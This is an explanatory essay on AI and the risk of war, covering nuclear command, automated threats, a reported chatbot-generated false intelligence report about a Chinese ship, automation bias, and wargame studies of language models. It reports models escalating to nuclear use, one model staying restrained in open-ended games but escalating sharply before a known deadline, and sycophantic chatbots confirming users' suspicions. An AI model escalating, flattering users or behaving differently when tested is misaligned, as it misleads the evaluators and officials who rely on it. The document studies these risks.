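It is hard to tell how far the United States has gone in using AI in its nuclear operations. Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help to analyse vast amounts of data. The quoted statement is too general to show whether this includes early warning. Scharre and Depp wrote in June that although nuclear operations were a low priority, work continued on uses such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack.

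### Would a government let a machine launch?

AI Frontiers considers it very unlikely that any government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders would be giving up the most important decision of their lives, and in a democracy even proposing this could end their careers. Authoritarian leaders are still less inclined to share power. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order the use of nuclear weapons.

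There is also little military need to delegate nuclear decisions to AI. Armed forces want AI to find moving targets and strike them repeatedly, as the United States did in Iran, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about secret programmes, since China would be unlikely to advertise publicly for such a system.

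The argument about power is strongest when a leader expects to be alive and able to give orders. A leader who fears that an attack will kill him, or that his generals will disobey, may see a machine as a way to keep control. Perimeter addressed the first of these fears, though a person still made the final decision to launch. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version for a similar reason.

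In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggested a different motive. They argued that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, including threats that support aggression. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could lead to Russia's own destruction. That risk would not stop a computer from carrying out the threat unless someone had programmed it to take the risk into account. The logic is the same as in the game of chicken, where a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves only the other driver able to swerve.

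In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz report three experiments in Britain that tested this idea. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Western intelligence confirms that the AI system is on.

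| Date | Respondents | Belief that Russia would carry out an automated threat | Support for defying an automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% for an ordinary threat |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
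| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | No difference, about 39% for both | About 9 percentage points lower |

The politicians' answers matter most because politicians are closest to the people who would decide. They were less willing to defy an automated threat than a non-automated one, even though they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. This fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Each politician also saw both versions, unlike members of the public, which may have drawn attention to the contrast.

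Another limitation of the experiments is that respondents may have reacted to Putin's extreme recklessness as much as to the automation, since in the scenario he publicly announces that he has handed the decision to a computer. In a real crisis, they would also have to judge whether the announcement was true, because a government that could secretly switch the system off might be bluffing.

An automated threat works best if a leader has really given up control, but AI Frontiers argues that leaders will refuse to do this. If a leader keeps a hidden override, his enemies may suspect it and defy the threat. The experiments therefore show a possible motive for delegation, but not that any government would act on it. If one did, the system would launch in response to its own warning sensors, and a false alarm like the one in 1983 could start a nuclear war without any officer having the chance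 to question it.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France jointly promised in 2022 to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. China took a similar position in the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden. Russia has made no comparable pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

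These positions appeared to stand in the summer of 2026. In June, Scharre and Depp called the Biden–Xi statement a valuable first step, and AI Frontiers cited it and section 1638 as barriers to delegation. Neither source mentioned any government withdrawing its commitment. But the statement is not a treaty, and Biden is no longer in office. In AI Frontiers' view, he and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered delegating a launch anyway. If so, the agreement did not change either government's plans, though it may give later negotiators something to build on.

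The pledges also cover less than they seem to. A government could keep its promise while using AI to detect an attack, judge whether it is real and recommend a response. Even Perimeter might qualify as human control, because an official in a bunker makes the final decision. A stricter pledge could require a person to check the evidence for an attack without relying on the software that raised the alarm. Other states would find it hard to verify compliance, because inspecting a rival's warning software would reveal secrets that could help them defeat it.

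## Bad advice from AI in a crisis

A government could keep its promise of human control over nuclear launches and still go to war because its leaders relied on false information from software. Such a war would not require autonomous weapons, since people would give every order.

The argument that bad advice could lead to catastrophe has four steps:

1. Officials rely on AI for facts or recommendations during a crisis between nuclear-armed states.
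2. AI gives them false information, or recommends more force than they would otherwise have considered.
3. Nobody corrects the mistake in time.
4. The officials take military action because of it, and the other side's response leads to a major war.

The evidence about false information now includes real incidents from 2026. The evidence about aggressive recommendations comes almost entirely from simulations.

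### A Chinese ship and a false report

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynetnews gives one of the fullest retellings.

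The incident began with information from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, however, the analyst supplied this mixture of sources. The difference matters because the analyst would presumably have read any intercepts they selected, but perhaps nobody had read them if the chatbot retrieved them by itself.

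The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. This may have done as much damage as the original error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. An officer who received a printout of a chatbot conversation would probably have asked for better evidence, but the finished report didn't show where its main claim came from.

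Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials took a closer look at the report. They discovered that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation before intercepting the ship.

All of this comes from people CNN did not name. Four sources described the move to intercept the ship, while Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the boarding preparations to two. The retellings also disagree about who said the most famous quotations. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, quotes one source as calling the intelligence "entirely false" and saying it "almost started a war", but The Indian Express attributes these remarks to two people.

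No official account has confirmed or corrected the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP. In China, Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quotes analysts who want the two countries to work together on AI safety, but no government spokesperson.

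CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The type of chatbot may not matter much. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who describes the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

### Danger or working safeguards?

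People found the error very late, though the episode can still be read as a success because they did find it and nobody was hurt. The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest, a colleague could have reviewed the report before it circulated, and commanders could have asked about the report's sources before sending up aircraft. If CNN's account is right, these checks either didn't happen or didn't work.

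If officials looked again because the rules require a second look before every boarding, the military has a dependable last check, but if they did so because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed how the report was verified, and US officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it.

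A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a check that catches 99% of such errors is only about twice as likely to have caught this one as a check that catches half of them.

The number of errors is also unknown. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations, meaning false output that sounds credible, have appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in five months and wrote tens of millions of prompts. If there were 30 million prompts and one in 100,000 led to a serious falsehood in an official report, there would be 300 false reports, and reviewers who caught 99% of them would miss three. Most would concern budgets or spare parts, but a single missed error about a Chinese ship could be enough to cause a crisis.

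A boarding would probably not have started a war by itself. In 1993 American intelligence claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious but did not retaliate with force. The case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI.

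The *Yinhe* is an imperfect comparison, because China agreed to that inspection and had a much weaker navy at the time. An armed boarding without consent during a war would have been more dangerous. Suppose it had a 10% chance of leading to shooting between American and Chinese forces, and the shooting had a 1% chance of growing into a major war. The overall risk of a major war would then have been 0.1%. With those invented numbers, "almost started a war" is an exaggeration, but 0.1% is still an alarming risk to take because nobody had checked a chatbot's answer.

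### The school in Minab

The same war began with a far deadlier mistake, although AI's role in it is disputed. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg, reporting on the Pentagon's internal investigation, said 123 children were killed.

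The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. This finding does not establish what AI contributed to the strike. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess.

Most of what is known about AI's role comes from officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains the first failure. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting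 database.

The officials also blamed haste and misplaced trust. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Maven system helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, but it evidently did not flag the school.

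Palantir, which develops Maven, replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies. This suggests that such tools could have helped prevent the strike, whether or not Maven contributed to it.

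Others blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported this view in March from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the project that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he adds that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for the work in 2017. On 23 October 2026, the retired general David Petraeus could still say only that he believed a human had made the final decision.

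These accounts are compatible, because people can make the final decision badly when they assume that software has checked the facts. No public evidence supports the allegation that AI chose to attack a school. The claim that staff relied on it too heavily has better support, but depends on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished inquiry.

The strike was terrible, but it gave no great power a reason to fight the United States. The same kind of error could lead to an attack on a more dangerous target. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. The bombing killed three Chinese citizens and caused a severe diplomatic crisis, but it did not lead to war.

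AI did not cause the error in Belgrade, but it could make such errors more frequent by increasing the number of targets that planners approve. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date. Planners who approve 50 targets a day will approve a wrong one about every 20 days. If they approve 1,000 a day, they will approve about one wrong target a day and have less time to notice it.

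### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong output from a machine, as the analyst did with the ship's cargo. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. If the officials' account of Minab is right, Central Command's staff made an error of omission. Requiring someone to approve each recommendation helps prevent errors of commission, but it does little about errors of omission, because there is no recommendation to question.

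The most studied military example is the Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The battery's operators sent the aircraft an electronic identification request, got no reply, and fired in what they thought was self-defence.

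The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That would have made sense in a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Software that mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for an enemy missile would have produced about four false targets. A crew that considered how rare real missiles were would have had good reason to doubt the software when it identified one.

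After the Tornado was shot down, one Patriot unit kept its launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a human decision. On 2 April, Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), the unit's screens showed what looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. The unit had learned to distrust the system, but its precaution still required the crew to know exactly what the system would do once the launchers were ready.

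Intelligence analysts usually have more time than Patriot crews, but several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure to produce reports quickly. They also feared that younger analysts, who are used to chatbots, may trust them without enough scrutiny.

An experiment by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn complicates that fear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People gave a first answer, received advice labelled as coming from a human analyst or from AI, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

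If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could worsen automation bias by leading sceptics to trust AI too much. Good training would have to continue beyond that stage. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task with no lives at stake. Professional analysts might be more careful, or they might be less careful with a chatbot because it gives a fluent explanation along with its answer.

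Research on chatbots gives some support to the more worrying possibility. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people spend less and less time scrutinising a language model's answers, and sometimes rely on the model even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with their users, create false confidence and reinforce existing beliefs. An officer who already suspects a Chinese ship could therefore ask a chatbot for a second opinion and have it repeat his suspicion in more authoritative language.

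Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects trust in a new military AI system to pass through three stages. Users begin overconfident, come to distrust the system after it fails, and with experience calibrate their trust to its reliability. The distrustful stage is also dangerous, because an officer who ignores a correct warning can cause a disaster.

Users can learn how far to trust a system only if they find out when it was wrong. Patriot crews found out in a terrible way. An analyst learns nothing from a false report that nobody reads again, and people who assess warnings of nuclear attack have no real attacks to learn from. Armed forces also rotate their people and replace their software, so someone who has learned where one chatbot fails may have to start again with its successor. A military could therefore judge the reliability of its missile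 defences well and still be overconfident about language models.

### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that gets every fact right could still give dangerous advice. Researchers mostly study what these models recommend by putting them in charge of imaginary countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024), began much of this work. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike. Some simulations started with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base.

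All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, even when the simulation began peacefully. They tended to build up their armed forces and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most extreme, and its output for one nuclear attack included the justification "We have it! Let's use it." But GPT-4-Base lacked the additional training that companies use to make chatbots helpful and safe, so a ministry would be unlikely to consult it. Companies have also long since replaced the other four models. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversation does not predict its behaviour in a crisis.

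Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against each other or against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Simulated accidents could make an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

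At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear war happened in three games, once because a model deliberately chose it and twice because accidents escalated the conflict. No model surrendered or made a concession, though some reduced the level of violence.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, and always lost to the other models. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply as that turn approached and won three-quarters of the time. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it a cautious adviser. Real crises often have deadlines, such as the expiry of an ultimatum or the arrival of a fleet, so tests without them could be badly misleading.

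Payne's 95% comes from games that all started with a serious confrontation between nuclear powers and had a winner and a loser, so it is not the chance that AI would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The models may have treated nuclear strikes as moves in a game because the setup was recognizably a game. Still, people also know that wargames are not real, and they seem to behave differently. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of American wargames and found that officials and other elite players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

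*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by giving 214 national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams of experts and teams simulated by the models showed considerable agreement on the overall response, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on many specific actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made little difference, although such people would presumably disagree with each other. A ministry that asks a model to simulate a debate among its advisers may therefore get much less disagreement than it needs.

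### What changes the advice

A model's advice also depends on the facts its users choose to include. In *The Prompt War*, Maxim Chupilkin (2025) asked models whether to intervene militarily in 640 short scenarios and ran each scenario 100 times, for 64,000 decisions. The scenarios varied domestic support, the probability of success, international condemnation, military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage, and whether the opportunity to act was about to disappear.

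High domestic support and a high probability of success had the most influence on the model's decision to intervene. Expected losses, including civilian deaths, had about half as much influence. A closing window of opportunity mattered only in combination with other factors. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed a similar pattern.

The result shows how easily a user could steer the AI. Officials who favour a war usually think it will succeed, and if they say so in the question, the model is more likely to agree with them. The result does not show that AI is unusually warlike, because elected leaders may well weigh the same factors in the same way.

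A model's advice can also depend on the user's nationality. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Some models were much more likely to recommend escalation than others, and the models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If this carried over to real use, an American official could get more aggressive advice than a Chinese official who consulted the same model about the same crisis.

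Some researchers think these tendencies are easy to correct. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter took a wargame in which an earlier study had found frequent escalation and added two simple interventions that required no technical skill or retraining of the model. Escalation fell substantially throughout the game. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, especially since the American government already uses them and will continue to.

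The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that language models are inherently aggressive. An agency could write cautious instructions once and apply them for every user, which is far cheaper than retraining thousands of officials. It would need to repeat the tests with each new model, because the same instructions may not restrain a different model.

But an official who finds the cautious advice too timid could remove those few sentences of instructions, or replace them with ones that make the advice more aggressive. Too much caution could also be harmful, for example if a model advised a government to ignore another country's preparations to invade. Advice should fit the situation, and a lower escalation score does not show that it does.

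Better instructions also do little about false information. A chatbot told to avoid escalation could still have misidentified the ship's cargo, and a cautious commander who believed the ship was carrying nuclear components might still have thought boarding it was the responsible choice.

### From simulations to real decisions

In nearly all of these simulations, the model makes the decision. In a government, it would advise people who can ignore it, who have other advisers, and who expect to live with the consequences. The simulations can show what a model might recommend, but the danger also depends on how often people follow a bad recommendation.

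Suppose officials in a certain kind of crisis would order an attack 2% of the time without AI. They now consult a model that recommends an attack in half of these crises, and when they would otherwise have decided against attacking, they follow that recommendation one time in 20. The chance of an attack rises to about 4.5%, even though they nearly always resist the advice. If they followed it only one time in 100, the chance would rise to about 2.5%. A simulation in which the model acts alone provides an estimate of how often the model recommends an attack, but not of how often officials would follow a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected.

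AI can also influence a decision without recommending one. A staff officer might use it to summarise intelligence or draft three options for a general, who would then choose among them without knowing what the AI had left out. The case of the Chinese ship was closer to this. The chatbot supplied a false fact, and people already at war over Iran's nuclear ambitions drew the obvious conclusion. Nobody reported that the chatbot had proposed a boarding.

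A more direct experiment would put many teams of experienced officials through the same simulated crisis, give some of them an AI adviser, and plant errors in its advice. The military could also test its reviewers during everyday work, much as airports test screeners by sending fake weapons through the scanners. If it slipped 200 false AI-assisted reports into exercises and reviewers caught 190, it would know that they catch about 95% of such reports, give or take three percentage points. Comparing that rate with the rate for false reports written entirely by people would show how much of the danger comes from AI.

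## Shifts in power, arms racing and preventive war

A government with reliable weapons and accurate information could still choose to start a preventive war, which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. This differs from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks an enemy attack is about to begin. The historian A.J.P. Taylor believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. If one great power seemed likely to gain a large enough lead from AI, its rivals might reason the same way.

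### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some way of dividing them that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is that a state whose power is growing cannot commit itself to limiting its future demands. It can promise to ask for no more than it has now, but its demands will become harder to refuse, and no court can enforce the promise. A rival in decline may therefore attack even if it is sure that nobody will ever invade it, because it expects the terms of peace to get worse.

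In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary without attacking anyone. Russia could not credibly promise to hold back, because it could break the promise once it was stronger. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

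### How large and how fast the shift must be

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 a year, such as influence over a region. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from next year on. The winner takes everything, but war permanently destroys 20% of its value. Both states value next year's benefits 5% less than this year's, so receiving 1 every year forever, starting this year, is worth 20 today. The numbers are invented, and the reasoning follows Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

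If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of 80, or 48 a year, which is worth 960 in total. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to get 70% of 80, or 56 a year, by fighting, and will accept no less in peace. That leaves the declining state at most 44 of the 100 available each year. Even if the rising state gives it all 100 in the first year, peace is worth only 936 to the declining state, so it fights, although both states could have been better off without a war.

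The result changes if the shift takes longer, because the rising state has more years to make concessions to its rival. In the table below, the shift happens evenly and the rising state concedes everything until the shift is complete.

| Fall in the declining state's chance of winning | Duration | Value of peace | Value of war now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 1 year | 936 | 960 | War |
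| 60% to 30% | 2 years | 989 | 960 | Peace is possible |
| 60% to 10% | 2 years | 700 | 960 | War |
| 60% to 10% | 7 years | 994 | 960 | Peace is possible |

Extra years of payment matter less to states that care nearly as much about the distant future as about the present. Let *p* be the rising state's chance of winning today, Δ the later increase in that chance, and *d* the share of value that war destroys. Fighting now gives the declining state (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year, and the best peace it can expect later gives it 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*). For such states, fighting is therefore better when Δ is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys 20% of the value, the rising state's chance of winning must increase by more than 25 percentage points for fighting to be better.

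This assumes that the rising state offers the best terms it can credibly promise. In Fearon's version, it offers the least that the declining state would accept. The declining state would then keep only the 24 a year it could expect from fighting with a 30% chance of winning, and a much smaller shift in power could lead to war.

### Whether AI could cause such a shift

Burdette and his colleagues at RAND describe six routes to war, including fear of a rival's coming advantage. For AI to create that fear, the rival's lead in AI must look large, last long enough to matter and turn into military power before others catch up.

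No such lead was apparent in late 2025. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. This did little to reassure them, because a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret. They also pointed out that AI can advance a field suddenly. Had predictions of protein structures kept improving at their 1994 to 2016 pace, they would not have become as accurate as those of the AI program AlphaFold until the 2070s.

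A comparable jump in the ability to find submarines would be alarming, but a state would still have to build the equipment. Generous and colleagues note that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They conclude that American defences may adapt too slowly. The same delays would slow a rival that had to build a fleet to exploit a discovery, though not one that used it to write better cyber weapons. Generous and colleagues also say that openly available models are not far behind those of the leading companies, so the lead might be short, and a state that expects to catch up soon has a good reason to wait.

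The industrial revolution shifted power greatly, but over a long time. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, recounts that Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by 7%. Rivals had decades to respond to each other, but the slow pace did not protect everyone. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

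Leaders must also believe the shift is coming. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It finds a significant risk of war before any state develops such a system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful, because policymakers who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It adds that destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible.

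That disbelief may not last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Hypothetical exercises are weak evidence of what a president would do, but these suggest that officials' views of the technology could matter as much as the technology itself.

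### Four competitions in future warfare

RAND's January 2026 study is the most useful guide to how AI might turn into military power. It examines four basic competitions and advises American forces to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". MIT's Security Studies Program summarised the study on its website, and ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains the finding on each competition.

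AI favours quantity over quality in military forces. The study describes a hypothetical battle between 300 autonomous fighters and 950 simpler drones, in which each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy, which favours the larger force. China's crewed J-20 might cost 4.7 times as much as one of these drones, so 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

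The study argues that the ability to hide forces keeps up with the ability to find them, mainly because AI can coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. It also argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a commander looking for tanks may need only a good approximation.

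The study predicts that senior leaders will continue to set objectives and local units will decide how to reach them, because each knows things the other doesn't and faster thinking does not remove that gap. It does not predict that command will pass to a single AI general or to swarms that run themselves.

In cyber conflict, AI could help defenders more than attackers by writing software with fewer flaws. But an AI security system is itself a target, and an attacker who took it over could reach the whole network. The benefit would also come slowly, because armed forces keep using old software for many years.

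If these findings are right, better AI would not by itself produce the sudden shift in the example. A rival with weaker software could compensate with numbers and decoys. According to the study, the advantage will go to whoever reorganises best, and Black likewise thinks that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology. The finding on quantity is less reassuring, because a state that could build drones much faster than its rivals might shift the balance without leading in AI.

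### Nuclear weapons and reassurance

Nuclear weapons make preventive war far less attractive. By the rule above, once war destroys half of what is at stake, even a shift from no chance of winning to certain victory does not make war unavoidable. If a nuclear war would destroy 95% of what is at stake, a declining state with a 60% chance of "winning" could expect to keep only 3% (60% of the remaining 5%). It would start that war only if its leaders expected living under a rival with superior AI to leave it with even less, making peace about as bad as a nuclear war.

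Some people do think so, at least about superintelligence. A preventive attack also need not be nuclear. A government might bomb a rival's data centre, hoping that the rival would not risk its own cities by retaliating. The danger is that a limited attack would escalate, which nuclear weapons make less likely but do not rule out.

The leading state could try to reassure the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might do this if it expected a decisive advantage. It finds that reassurance would be hard if rivals were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it to dominate them, but more promising if they were unsure. The numbers in the first example support this. If the declining state thought the one-year shift had only a 50% chance of happening, peace would be worth up to about 1,160 to it, well above the 960 it could expect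 from war.

Fearon notes that a rising state can also give away some of its new strength. European powers used to let rivals take territory to compensate for their own gains. A government could likewise share its AI models, but it would struggle to prove it had not kept a better one. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons. There is no comparable test for what an AI system might do.

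### Expecting a quick victory

Leaders might also start a war because they overestimate AI. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often expect new technology to bring them a rapid victory. In 1914, Germany's leaders feared Russia's growth, which gave them a reason to fight soon. Germany had excellent railways and a powerful arms industry, and its Schlieffen Plan called for defeating France rapidly and then turning on Russia. The plan made the war look easy to win. Germany lost four years later, after 10 million deaths.

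AI could encourage a similar mistake because leaders may expect it to allow fast attacks on command systems, and perhaps the removal of an enemy's leadership in a single blow. Brookings also cites America's invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A list of wars that went badly suggests that plans for a short war deserve suspicion, but it cannot show how often overconfidence leads to war because it leaves out overconfident leaders who never attacked.

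Overconfidence can prevent a settlement even if the balance of power is stable. If a prize is worth 100 and war would destroy 20% of it, a state that thinks it has a 70% chance of winning will refuse any share below 56, and a rival that thinks it has a 60% chance will refuse any share below 48. No division of the prize can satisfy both, because those shares add up to 104.

States find it hard to correct such beliefs because proving their strength can reveal information that helps a rival. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia supposed, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. AI makes this problem worse because a state cannot display an algorithm as it can display tanks or missiles, and a government that demonstrates a cyber weapon shows its rival which flaw to fix.

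### Whether there is an AI arms race

Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more states of roughly equal strength, whose policies depend closely on each other, increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race growth exceeds 10% and may reach 20 to 25%.

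Scharre argued in 2021 that, by this standard, there was no AI arms race. Bloomberg Government had counted about $5 billion for AI research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of the total. Scharre later called the rivalry an "adoption competition", which emphasises how well militaries use the technology rather than how much they spend on it.

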